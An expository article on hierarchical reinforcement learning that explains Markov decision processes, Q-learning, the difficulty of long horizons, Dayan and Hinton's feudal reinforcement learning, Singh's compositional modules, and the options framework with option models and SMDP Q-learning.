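# Options, goal-conditioned value functions and feudal reinforcement learning

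## Sequential decisions, value functions and the problem of long horizons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a program steering a robot or playing a game, can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In its standard form, the agent chooses an action at every time step, but people rarely decide that way. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes a traveller who first considers a whole journey to a distant city, then chooses between flying and driving, and much later picks up a telephone to call a taxi.

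Two formulations let a reinforcement-learning agent make those larger choices. In the options framework, the agent selects a behaviour that runs for many steps and then stops. With a goal-conditioned value function, it selects a goal, and a single learned function estimates how well it can reach that goal from its current state. Both have roots in work of the early 1990s, including feudal reinforcement learning, in which high-level learners set tasks for lower-level ones. Both also use the same small set of mathematical ideas, starting with the Markov decision process.

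### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. At time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, which describes its situation, and chooses an action $a_t$. One step later the environment produces a numerical reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier states and actions. Two functions summarize the environment: $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$, and $r(s,a)$, the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. An action that lasts exactly one step is called a primitive action, and an ordinary MDP has only primitive actions.

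Take a corridor of 101 cells, numbered 0 to 100. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step left or right (a step left from cell 0 leaves it in place). Stepping into cell 100 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns nothing.

The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

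The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. An agent that walks straight down the corridor collects a return of $\gamma^{99}$, which is about 0.37 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 0.00003 for $\gamma = 0.9$. A learner with noisy estimates could hardly tell the smaller value from zero, so long tasks need a discount factor close to 1.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

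A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, a probability for each action. Its state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Its action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. In a finite MDP at least one policy does as well as or better than every other policy in every state. The value functions of such an optimal policy carry a star, and they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

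$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. There is one such equation per state, and with $\gamma$ below 1 the system has exactly one solution. Nearly every method in this field approximates that solution.

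An agent that knows $V^*$ still needs $p$ and $r$ to work out which action attains the maximum. The version for action values removes the need:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

With $Q^*$ in hand, the agent compares the numbers for its current state and takes the action with the largest.

### Learning from experience

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates $Q^*$ without knowing $p$ or $r$ at all. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, with reward $r$, the learner adjusts one number:

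$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The first two terms in the bracket form the target, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose the agent steps right from cell 98 into cell 99. Its estimate for that step is still 0, and its best estimate in cell 99 is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.495 and the estimate for the step rises to 0.0495.

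The target contains one of the learner's own estimates. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and methods that do it by comparing successive estimates are called temporal-difference (TD) learning. The learner can update before an episode ends, but any error in the estimate for $s'$ carries into the estimate for $s$. With Monte Carlo methods, the learner instead waits until the episode ends, adds up the rewards it received and averages these totals over many episodes. This avoids the error from bootstrapping, but the estimates vary more because many random events can affect the total reward in a long episode.

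The target also uses the maximum over next actions, regardless of which action the agent takes next, so the agent can act at random and still learn the values of the best policy. Learning about one way of behaving from data produced by another is called off-policy learning. For a table of values, Q-learning provably converges to $Q^*$ as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule. Off-policy learning is important for long actions because it lets an agent, in principle, use one stream of experience to learn about many behaviours or goals at once.

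A table of values is impractical for large problems. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$ positions, and a learner can visit only a tiny fraction of them. A function approximator replaces the table with an adjustable formula, now usually a neural network, that has far fewer parameters than there are states and returns a value for any state. It generalises when experience in one state changes its estimates for others, including states the agent has never seen. The crudest version sorts 1,000 states into ten groups of 100 and keeps one value per group, so an update from one state also applies to the other 99 in its group. This helps if the states in a group are alike and introduces errors if they are not. Some guarantees that hold for tables also no longer hold with function approximation. When it is combined with bootstrapping and off-policy data, the estimates can grow without limit.

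### Planning with a model

Learning in this sense uses experience, while planning uses computation and a model that predicts the next state and reward for a given state and action. Sutton and colleagues use "planning" for any computation of value functions from such a model. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning at several time scales, explains that planning is useful in practice because real interaction takes time and can carry risk.

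The simplest planner is value iteration, which uses the Bellman optimality equation as an update rule. It starts with any values, computes the right-hand side of the equation for every state, takes the results as the new values, and repeats. Each pass over all the states is called a sweep.

Adding planning to learning can reduce the experience an agent needs. In a well-known demonstration on a maze of 47 cells, a plain Q-learning agent needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal behaviour. An agent that followed each real step with 50 more updates, using transitions recalled from a learned model, needed about three.

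### Why long horizons are hard

Value iteration on the corridor starts with every value at zero. The first sweep changes only cell 99, which gets the value 1 because one step from it earns the reward. The second sweep gives cell 98 the value 0.99, and each later sweep carries information about the reward back by one more cell. The value of cell 0 stays at zero until the 100th sweep, and an agent there has no reason to prefer right to left.

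If the location of the reward is already known, a sweep can start beside the goal and work backwards, updating values in place, and finish the corridor in one pass. But that pass is still a chain of 100 updates, each of which depends on the one before. One-step Q-learning needs the same chain and has less control over the order. If the agent walks straight to the goal every time, information about the reward spreads back by one cell per episode.

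With exact arithmetic the chain is only slow, but with function approximation it also accumulates error. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in a harsher corridor, a "combination-lock" task. Each state has two actions. The correct one, fixed at random beforehand, moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered the corridor evenly, so exploration played no part. The paper compared two versions of DQN (Q-learning with a deep neural network), one that bootstrapped after a single step and one that bootstrapped after 64. As the corridor grew from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step version deteriorated faster. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's action values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks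 and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

The same researchers also trained four standard methods on simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded transitions per task. None solved every task, and all failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Accumulated bootstrapping error cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the four methods imitates the recorded behaviour without learning any values. Park and colleagues point to a second difficulty, in the policy itself. The right first move towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of everything in between, which makes the policy complicated for a network to fit.

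Bootstrapping after several steps shortens the chain. With ten-step updates, the corridor takes ten rounds instead of 100. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, object that this only divides the horizon by a constant that needs tuning for each task, and that using observed rewards over more steps brings back the variance of Monte Carlo estimates. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that cutting recorded experience into short pieces also changes the learning problem and can destroy information that no algorithm could recover. The paper accepts that shorter horizons often help in practice, but focuses on cases where they cannot be safe.

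All of this applies only if the agent has found the reward at least once. If it steps left or right at random, it needs 10,100 steps on average to reach cell 100 for the first time. In a combination lock that requires 100 correct choices in a row, random guessing takes about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ steps. Longer commitments help in the plain corridor, where an agent that picks a direction at random and keeps to it for ten steps at a time arrives after 1,100 steps on average. They would not help with the lock unless the ten steps happened to be the correct ones. Klissarov and colleagues point out that temporally extended behaviour can improve exploration when it suits the environment, but can make exploration pathologically bad when it does not.

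Planners face a further problem, since the model is usually learned and therefore slightly wrong. To look 100 steps ahead with a one-step model, the planner feeds each prediction back in as the input for the next, and the mistakes compound. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate. Let $\epsilon$ bound the error of a single prediction, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. For $L$ above 1, the error after $H$ steps can then grow roughly like

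$$\frac{\epsilon L^H}{L-1}$$

With $L = 1.05$ and $H = 100$, the worst-case error is about 2,600 times the one-step error. The error stays bounded where the dynamics pull nearby states together. But a planner searches for whatever looks best under its model, so it tends to find places where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

One remedy is to predict further ahead in a single call to the model. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that takes a sequence of actions and predicts the state at the end of it, which divides the number of chained predictions by the length of the sequence. The paper reports usable imagined trajectories of more than 100 steps. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same idea to improve a policy through its model. A fixed sequence of actions is about the simplest kind of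 long action, but the agent can't react to changes while carrying it out. If a door swings shut after the third step, the agent keeps walking into it until the sequence ends.

### What must one specify about a long action?

If an agent can choose a long course of behaviour as a single unit, as it chooses a primitive action, it must know what to do at each step, including when events do not go as expected. It must know when the behaviour ends, so that it can make its next choice. A planner must also predict where the behaviour will leave the agent, how long it will take, and how much reward the agent will collect.

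The options framework handles long horizons by describing each long action separately. An option is a policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops. Sutton and colleagues wanted the smallest extension of the MDP that would allow such behaviour, and they defined options so that a primitive action is an option that lasts one step. An agent can then choose among long and short actions using the same methods. The behaviour inside an option can be anything, and need not aim at a particular state. However, a person or an algorithm has to come up with each option.

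Goal-conditioned methods represent a whole family of long actions at once, provided each action can be defined as reaching a goal. The agent learns one function for many goals, so specifying a goal selects the behaviour that pursues it, and a function approximator can generalise to goals the agent has never practised. Because any state can serve as a goal, the agent can estimate the value of a long trajectory by joining two shorter ones. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) repeatedly halves recorded trajectories down to single steps, then learns values from the shortest pieces upwards. A trajectory of 100 steps takes seven rounds of joining, compared with 100 rounds of one-step updates.

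## Feudal reinforcement learning: managers that set tasks for sub-managers

Feudal reinforcement learning splits an agent into layers of learners. A learner in one layer, the manager, sets a task for a learner in the layer below and rewards it for carrying the task out. Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the system on a feudal estate, which they regarded as an extreme form of control. A manager can reward and punish its sub-managers as it likes, but it has a super-manager of its own to satisfy. (Later papers date the work to 1992 or 1993, because the conference took place in one year and the proceedings appeared in the next.)

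### Commands in a maze

In the paper's example, an agent has to find a goal at an unknown location in a maze. The smaller version has 8 by 8 squares and a U-shaped barrier. Dayan and Hinton cut this maze into quarters, each quarter into four blocks, and each block into four squares. Every area larger than a square has its own manager, which is a Q-learner with its own table of values.

| Manager's area | Managers | Commands it can receive | Commands it can give |
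|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze | 1 | Search here | Move one quarter north, south, east or west; search here |
| Quarter (4 × 4 squares) | 4 | Four moves; search here | Move one block north, south, east or west; search here |
| Block (2 × 2 squares) | 16 | Four moves; search here | Move one square north, south, east or west |

"Search here" means the levels below should look for the goal inside the agent's current area. The whole-maze manager always works under this command, since there is nowhere else to go. Block managers cannot give it, because the agent cannot search inside a single square.

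A manager's Q-value can be written $Q(x, c, u)$, where $x$ is the part of the manager's area that contains the agent, $c$ is the command the manager has received, and $u$ is a command it might give. In the maze, these values measure path length, so lower is better.

Suppose the agent is in the north-east quarter and the whole-maze manager orders a move south. The quarter's manager looks up its values for the agent's current block under the command "south", which estimate the length of the path to either of the two blocks just across the southern border. If a wall is in the way, the best choice may be to go one block west first. "West" then becomes the block manager's command $c$, and the block manager picks a move of one square. Under a different command, it might pick a different move from the same square. At every level the choice is partly random, and commands with better values are more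 likely.

The command "south" initially has no meaning for a sub-manager. The sub-manager learns which choices earn reward when it receives that command, and after training, the command's meaning is the behaviour it triggers.

After giving a command, a manager makes no new choice until the agent enters a different area at that manager's level of detail. The whole-maze manager, for example, gives no new command while the agent stays within one quarter. Some commands can never succeed, such as one to search a quarter that does not contain the goal, so the system needs a time-out to end them.

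A step of one square may also take the agent into a new block or a new quarter. The Q-values change at each level where the step crosses a boundary, but only if all the levels below were carrying out their orders. Suppose the whole-maze manager has ordered south, the quarter's manager has ordered west, and a random move takes the agent over the southern border. The agent is now in the right quarter, but the whole-maze manager's value for "south" stays the same because the move did not follow the order to go west. A manager therefore learns only what its commands achieve when the levels below obey them.

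### Reward hiding and information hiding

Dayan and Hinton set two principles for what passes between levels. The first, reward hiding, is that a manager rewards a sub-manager for completing the task it set, whether or not this helped with anything else. A sub-manager told to go south earns its reward for doing so even if the goal lies to the north, and earns nothing if it disobeys and happens to bring the agent to the goal. This reward is a pseudo-reward, which the agent generates internally and which is distinct from the environment's reward.

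Reward hiding lets the lower levels learn from the first border crossing onwards, and Dayan and Hinton point out that they can become quite competent before the agent has ever reached the goal. A manager's early mistakes also do less harm, because a sub-manager can learn to carry out a command even if the command was a bad idea.

Under the second principle, information hiding, each manager receives only the detail it needs for its own choices. The manager of a quarter receives the block the agent is in, but not the exact square. A sub-manager has no access to the command its manager received, and a super-manager has no access to the choices its manager made in carrying out a command. A manager does need a signal that a task is complete and a rough measure of the effort it took.

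This keeps each decision small. The whole-maze manager compares five commands in each of four quarters, so it stores 20 values however large the maze is. The whole system stores more values than a flat learner, though. For the 8 by 8 maze, the table above gives a total of 1,700, while flat Q-learning needs 256 (four moves in each of 64 squares). Many of the extra values describe how to carry out commands that the current goal may never require.

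### The 32 by 32 maze

Dayan and Hinton compared their system with ordinary one-step Q-learning on a similar 32-by-32 maze. After a given number of learning iterations, they measured how many steps the agent took to reach the goal, averaged over all test locations.

The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves that did not carry out any higher-level command, and it had to learn not to order impossible moves or searches in the wrong places. Later, it learned the way to the goal much more quickly than the flat system. The paper attributes this to better exploration. Once the upper levels favour one part of the maze, the agent can get there in a few large moves without exploring every square on the way.

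Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal and found a similar pattern. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but once it did, it could explore efficiently because its low-level values still described how to get around the maze. Tests on mazes of different sizes suggested that the feudal system's advantage appears after fewer iterations when the task is more complex.

Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. One-step Q-learning is also a weak baseline because it learns slowly when paths are long. The division into quarters suits a maze, but they say the system would not perform well if the large areas were made up of smaller ones that did not adjoin.

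At first, the levels learned entirely from the bottom up, as expected from the update rule. Later, the highest levels learned good commands and began to guide the levels below. The upper levels have far fewer states, so it is easier to work out what to do there.

### What the hierarchy costs

Most of the moves the system learned were correct, except to the right of the barrier. Some moves led to detours. From one square the agent went north although south was better, which was due to the way the maze was divided, according to the paper.

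Information hiding can also cause detours. A sub-manager with access to its super-manager's task could sometimes bypass its own manager and take a better route. But if every sub-manager had all such information, each would have a state space as large as the whole problem's, and the hierarchy would lose its purpose.

Every sub-manager also has to learn every task its manager can set, including tasks that no good route requires. This can be very inefficient for a single fixed goal. Dayan and Hinton therefore expected the method to be more useful where the tasks can change. For example, moving east out of a certain quarter may be useless for the current goal but necessary for a later one.

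Dayan and Hinton are more concerned that the higher levels are not Markov. In the 32 by 32 maze, a quarter contains 256 squares, and the whole-maze manager treats them all as one state. If a barrier runs through the quarter, a move south may take a few steps from one side and a long detour from the other. The manager can't distinguish the two sides, so no single value for "south" can be right for both. Dayan and Hinton accept that this can make a problem insoluble. They suggest adding a method by Moore and Atkeson that detects such cases and switches to a finer division.

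A manager also faces an environment that keeps changing during training, because the same command has different results as the sub-managers improve. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, objected that feudal Q-learning does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. In 2023, Carvalho, Melo and Santos proved that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) outlines the proof. The manager's environment depends smoothly on the behaviour below it, so the environment stabilises as that behaviour does, which allows Q-learning to converge. However, convergence does not supply information that a coarse state leaves out, so a manager that cannot tell the two sides of a barrier apart during training still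 cannot do so afterwards.

The overall route may not be the best even when every level has learned its own task perfectly. Dietterich calls a hierarchy recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies beneath it, and he shows that such a hierarchy may not be the best overall. The difference disappears if each subtask can end in only one state. In the feudal maze, "south" can end in either of two blocks. A sub-manager that minimises its own path will head for the nearer block, even if the other is closer to the goal.

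### Observed states as goals

The maze system has a fixed set of commands, but Dayan and Hinton saw that a manager could find its own commands. It could record which states followed its earlier choices and then set those states as goals for its sub-managers. The manager would only need to reward the right transitions consistently.

This suggestion anticipates relabelling, in which an agent learns from recorded experience as if it had been pursuing a different goal. One procedure in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) picks a recorded transition and a goal at random, then updates the estimated value of the recorded action for that goal.

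Dayan and Hinton proposed observed states as a source of goals, but not as a way to reuse failed attempts. If the whole-maze manager orders "south" and the agent ends up one quarter to the east, the manager's values do not change. With relabelling, the agent could treat the same steps as a successful attempt at "east".

### Choosing a sub-manager or setting a task

A manager in such a hierarchy can choose which sub-manager acts and what task to set. Dayan and Hinton studied only the choice of task, with a single sub-manager available at each place. They describe their work as the converse of a system by Satinder Singh, in which a manager chooses among sub-managers.

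In *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, Singh (1992) used a simulated robot in an 8 by 8 room with obstacles. Three elemental tasks required it to reach location A, B or C by the shortest path. Three composite tasks joined these in sequence, such as "visit A and then C". The robot received a penalty of 0.05 for each step and a reward of 1 only when it finished the whole task. It was given a code for each task that did not indicate the task's parts.

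The system had three Q-learning modules and a gate that chose which module controlled the robot. Singh did not assign tasks to the modules. After each step, the module whose estimate fitted best was adjusted the most, and the gate became more likely to choose it in similar situations. Over time, each module specialised in one location.

The modules could be reused because of a simple relation between the values of elemental and composite tasks. Suppose that there is no discounting and that each step costs the same whatever the task. When the robot performs elemental task $T$ as the $l$-th part of composite task $C$, the action values satisfy

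$$Q^{C}_{T}(s,a) = Q^{T}(s,a) + K(C,l)$$

The term $K(C,l)$ accounts for the value of the remaining parts and for any difference in reward at the end of $T$. It does not depend on the state or the action, so the best action for $T$ alone is also the best action for $T$ within $C$. Once the modules have learned the elemental tasks, the system needs only one extra number for each part of a composite task.

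Singh compared this system with one that had a separate module for each of the six tasks. The separate modules did better at first because they learned the elemental tasks quickly, but they took much longer to learn the composite ones. Like the feudal system, Singh's started slowly, but it learned all six tasks rapidly once the gate was choosing well. In another run, Singh trained one module to reach C, added a second module, and then trained the system on "visit B and then C". The second module learned to reach B without practising that task on its own.

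Singh's modules resemble options in that each contains its own way of behaving, but they lack an option's rule for when to stop. Instead, the gate chooses a module at every time step. Its inputs are the task and a record of which targets the robot has reached, but not the robot's position, so a trained gate tends to keep the same module in control until the robot reaches the next target.

Setting a task resembles choosing a goal, because $Q(x,c,u)$ takes the command as an input alongside the state, just as a goal-conditioned value function takes the goal. However, the maze system has only five commands and stores their values in tables instead of using a function approximator, so learning to go south doesn't improve its value estimates for going east.

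### How far does "roots" describe the connection?

The feudal system shares ideas with the later work on options and goal-conditioned value functions, but both drew more directly on other research. Sutton and colleagues cite the feudal paper once in their 1999 options paper, in an introductory list of 29 works. When they credit earlier research for the basic theory of planning and learning with options, they include four papers that Singh published in 1992. For learning through subgoals, they cite five works, including one by Singh but not the feudal paper. Singh also co-wrote the options paper, so the link between his earlier work and options is well documented.

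Feudal learning also differs from options in its technical approach. *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, a 1998 survey by McGovern, Precup and colleagues, including all three who wrote the options paper, lists feudal learning among many related efforts. According to the survey, options differ from most hierarchical methods because they keep the original states and change only the time scale of the actions. Feudal learning changes both the states and the time scale, since its upper levels merge many squares into one state. Sutton and colleagues warn that plans over merged states generally come with no guarantee that the agent will achieve the planned value, even if the model is correct.

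The link to goal-conditioned value functions is no more direct. Schaul and colleagues do not cite the feudal paper, which Peter Dayan co-wrote. They do cite a 2002 paper by Foster and Dayan, on structure shared by value functions for different goals, and describe it as perhaps the closest earlier work. They cite Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work on hierarchical learning for the idea that a high-level policy could choose any goal as a long action.

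The feudal system had predecessors. Dayan and Hinton credit earlier work by Hinton in 1987 and Watkins in 1989. They also describe a system that Jameson developed independently, in which a high-level agent gave slowly changing commands to a low-level agent and the two learned to balance a pole.

Dietterich classifies methods by how their subtasks are defined, rather than by whether a manager chooses a sub-manager or sets a task. He puts Singh, Kaelbling, and Dayan and Hinton in one family because they define a subtask by when it is complete and what reward completion earns, and options in another because in their simple form a programmer supplies the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats feudal learning as an early form of task decomposition, alongside MAXQ and hierarchical abstract machines, in which a hand-designed controller restricts the policy.

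The evidence suggests that feudal learning is an early idea related to both options and goal-conditioned value functions, but not that both developed from it. Its influence is clearest in the manager-and-worker systems of deep reinforcement learning, including FeUdal Networks, which is named after it.

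## Options: a policy with rules for starting and stopping

In the feudal maze, a command ended when the agent crossed a border between areas or when a time-out expired. An option has its own stopping rule, so an agent can use it without a fixed hierarchy. Sutton and colleagues define an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
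- The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs.
- The termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability $\beta(s)$ that the option stops when the agent arrives in state $s$.

Suppose the agent chooses the option in a state $s_t$ that belongs to $I$. It draws an action from $\pi$ for $s_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. With probability $\beta(s_{t+1})$ the option stops there, and the agent chooses again among the options that can start in $s_{t+1}$. Otherwise it draws its next action from $\pi$ for $s_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. The agent first applies $\beta$ after the first action, so every option lasts at least one step. The option also stops when the episode ends.

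The agent looks at the state before every action, so it can respond if a door swings shut, unlike an agent that carries out a fixed sequence of actions.

### A docking robot and four rooms

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger and with a gridworld of four rooms.

| Option | Initiation set $I$ | Policy $\pi$ | Termination condition $\beta$ |
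|---|---|---|---|
| Dock with the charger | States with the charger in sight | A hand-written docking controller | 1 if the robot has docked or the charger is out of sight, otherwise 0 |
| Go to one hallway of a room | All cells of the room, plus its other hallway | A shortest path to the target hallway that keeps clear of the other one | 0 inside the room, 1 everywhere else, including both hallways |
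| Primitive action $a$ | States in which $a$ is available | Always $a$ | 1 everywhere |

The four rooms form a two-by-two block. Neighbouring rooms share a wall with a one-cell gap, called a hallway, so there are four hallways and each room opens onto two of them. Each room has one option for each of its hallways, which makes eight hallway options. The primitive actions are up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3, and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is.

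One option leads from the upper-left room to the hallway on its right. The agent can start it anywhere in the room or in the hallway at the bottom, through which it may enter the room. The termination condition $\beta$ is 1 in the bottom hallway, but the option can still start there because $\beta$ applies only when the agent arrives in a state. From that hallway, the agent first tries to move up into the room. If it slips sideways into the wall instead, it stays in the hallway and the option ends.

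### Why the policy can be partial

Together, the initiation set and the termination condition limit where a policy has to be defined. For options like these, it is natural to require that every state in which the option might continue also belongs to $I$:

$$\{ s : \beta(s) < 1 \} \subseteq I$$

The option then always stops when the agent leaves $I$, so $\pi$ only has to be defined for states in $I$. An engineer writing the docking controller needs no rules for places where the charger is out of sight. Each hallway policy covers one room and one extra cell rather than the whole grid.

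Some later work omits the initiation set. For simplicity, *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) defines an option by only its policy and stopping rule.

### Primitive actions and sequences

The last row of the table shows how a primitive action fits the definition. Sutton and colleagues chose the word "option", which does not suggest length, because they wanted one name for short and long actions.

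An agent can also run one option after another and treat the pair as a new option. If it joins primitive actions, the result is a fixed sequence, which older planning research called a macro-operator. Even if both options choose their actions from the current state alone, the combined option usually does not, because the right action in a given state may depend on whether the first option has finished.

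### Time-outs and semi-Markov options

A Markov option uses only the current state to choose actions and decide when to stop, so it cannot implement a time-out unless the state includes a clock. Suppose the docking robot should give up after 100 steps. If it is in the same state at step 3 and at step 100, it should continue the first time and stop the second, but a rule based only on the state cannot distinguish the two visits.

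Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, in which $\pi$ and $\beta$ may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but not on anything earlier. An option that chooses among other options can be semi-Markov even if all the lower-level options are Markov.

Klissarov and colleagues describe replacing the time-out with a probability $1/H$ of stopping at every step, which keeps the option Markov. The average duration is then $H$ steps, but individual runs vary widely, so enforcing a hard limit still requires counting steps. For $H = 100$, about 10% of runs end within the first ten steps, and about 13% are still going after 200.

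### Policies over options

A policy over options $\mu$ gives the probability $\mu(s,o)$ of choosing option $o$ in state $s$. The agent picks an option, runs it until it stops, and then picks another in the state it has reached.

The resulting stream of primitive actions is also a policy in the original MDP. Sutton and colleagues call it the flat policy, and it is usually not Markov. In a cell of the upper-left room, for example, the agent's position alone does not determine its action, because it may step right if it is heading for the right-hand hallway and down if it is heading for the bottom one.

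Value functions are defined for options much as they are for actions. $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the agent follows $\mu$, and $Q^\mu(s,o)$ is the expected return when it runs $o$ until it terminates and then follows $\mu$. For a set of options $O$, let $V^*_O$ and $Q^*_O$ be the values under the best policy that chooses only from $O$. $V^*_O$ can't exceed the ordinary optimal value $V^*$, because every option consists of primitive actions. The two are equal if $O$ includes all the primitive actions, but can differ otherwise. With only the eight hallway options, for instance, the agent has no reliable way to reach a goal in the middle of a room.

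### An MDP with options is a semi-Markov decision process

In a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), actions take varying amounts of time. An SMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, an expected discounted reward and a joint distribution over the next state and the time it takes to get there. Sutton and colleagues state a theorem that, for any MDP and any fixed set of options on it, the process of choosing among those options and running each to its end is an SMDP.

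The proof checks each part of the definition of a semi-Markov decision process. The states are those of the MDP, and the actions are the options. Given the starting state and option, the reward, end state and duration have well-defined distributions, because the MDP is Markov and the option's choices depend only on events since it started. This is why the definition of a semi-Markov option rules out dependence on anything earlier.

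Ronald Parr had proved a very similar result in detail in his 1998 thesis, and Sutton and colleagues say their version follows more or less directly from the definitions. The result is useful because researchers had already worked out Bellman equations, planning methods and convergence results for SMDPs, and all of these now apply to options.

The theorem requires the agent to run each option to its end and the set of options to stay fixed. An agent that interrupts its options is effectively using a different set. If the agent is still learning the policies inside its options, the SMDP changes as they improve, much as a feudal manager's environment changes while its sub-managers learn.

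### The option model

To plan with an option, an agent needs to predict what the option will do. The form of the prediction follows from splitting the return at the moment the option ends. Suppose the agent starts $o$ in $s$ at time $t$, and the option ends $k$ steps later in state $s'$. The return is

$$\underbrace{r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}}_{\text{during the option}} \; + \; \gamma^k \times (\text{return from } s' \text{ onwards})$$

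The expected value of the first part is the reward half of the model:

$$r(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} \,\big]$$

In the second part, both $k$ and $s'$ are random. If the agent follows $\mu$ after the option ends, the expected value of this part is a sum over all end states and durations:

$$\sum_{s'} \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \Pr(s',k)\, \gamma^k\, V^\mu(s')$$

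Here $\Pr(s',k)$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. $V^\mu(s')$ does not depend on $k$, so everything else can be collected into one number for each end state:

$$p_\gamma(s' \mid s,o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(s',k)$$

This is the second half of the model, a discounted distribution over end states. The subscript distinguishes these numbers from ordinary probabilities. They sum to less than 1 when $\gamma$ is below 1, because each is discounted more the later the option ends.

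The discount has to be inside the sum because duration and end state can be related. Suppose that, with $\gamma = 0.9$, an option ends in state A after two steps half the time and in state B after ten steps the other half. The correct weights are $0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.405$ for A and $0.5 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.174$ for B. A model that stored plain probabilities and the average duration of six steps would give both states a weight of about 0.27, which is too low for A and too high for B.

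Folding in the discount also gives options and primitive actions the same kind of model. For a primitive action, $p_\gamma$ is simply $\gamma$ times the ordinary transition probability. The Bellman optimality equation for a set of options is then

$$V^*_O(s) = \max_{o} \Big[ r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)\, V^*_O(s') \Big]$$

where the maximum is over the options available in $s$. No separate $\gamma$ appears, and the equation does not need to distinguish an option that lasts one step from one that lasts 50. In their 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues say that this interchangeability in planning methods such as value iteration is what dictates the precise form of the model.

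The compression also loses information, because a small $p_\gamma$ may mean either that the option rarely ends in that state or that it takes a long time to get there. The model is valid for only one discount factor, so a planner that changes $\gamma$ needs a new model.

The model need not take up much memory. In the rooms, a table of $p_\gamma$ for one hallway option nominally has an entry for every pair of starting and end cells. But from any cell inside the room, the option can end only in one of the room's two hallways, so only two entries per starting cell are above zero.

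### SMDP Q-learning

An agent without a model can learn option values from experience. In SMDP Q-learning, which Bradtke and Duff introduced in 1995, it waits until the option ends and then makes one update:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o) \Big]$$

Here $r$ is the discounted reward collected while the option runs and $k$ is the number of steps it takes. Suppose an option takes five steps to reach a hallway without collecting any reward, and the best option there has an estimated value of 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $0.9^5 \times 0.8$, or about 0.47. Information about the reward moves back across the whole room in one update, while one-step Q-learning would need five. The estimates converge to $Q^*_O$ under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning.

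Sutton and colleagues tested this method in the rooms with three sets of options: the primitive actions, the hallway options, and both together. The agent started in the upper-left corner and chose at random 10% of the time. With hallway options it reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode, before it had learned anything. That early gain must come from exploration, as with the longer commitments in the corridor.

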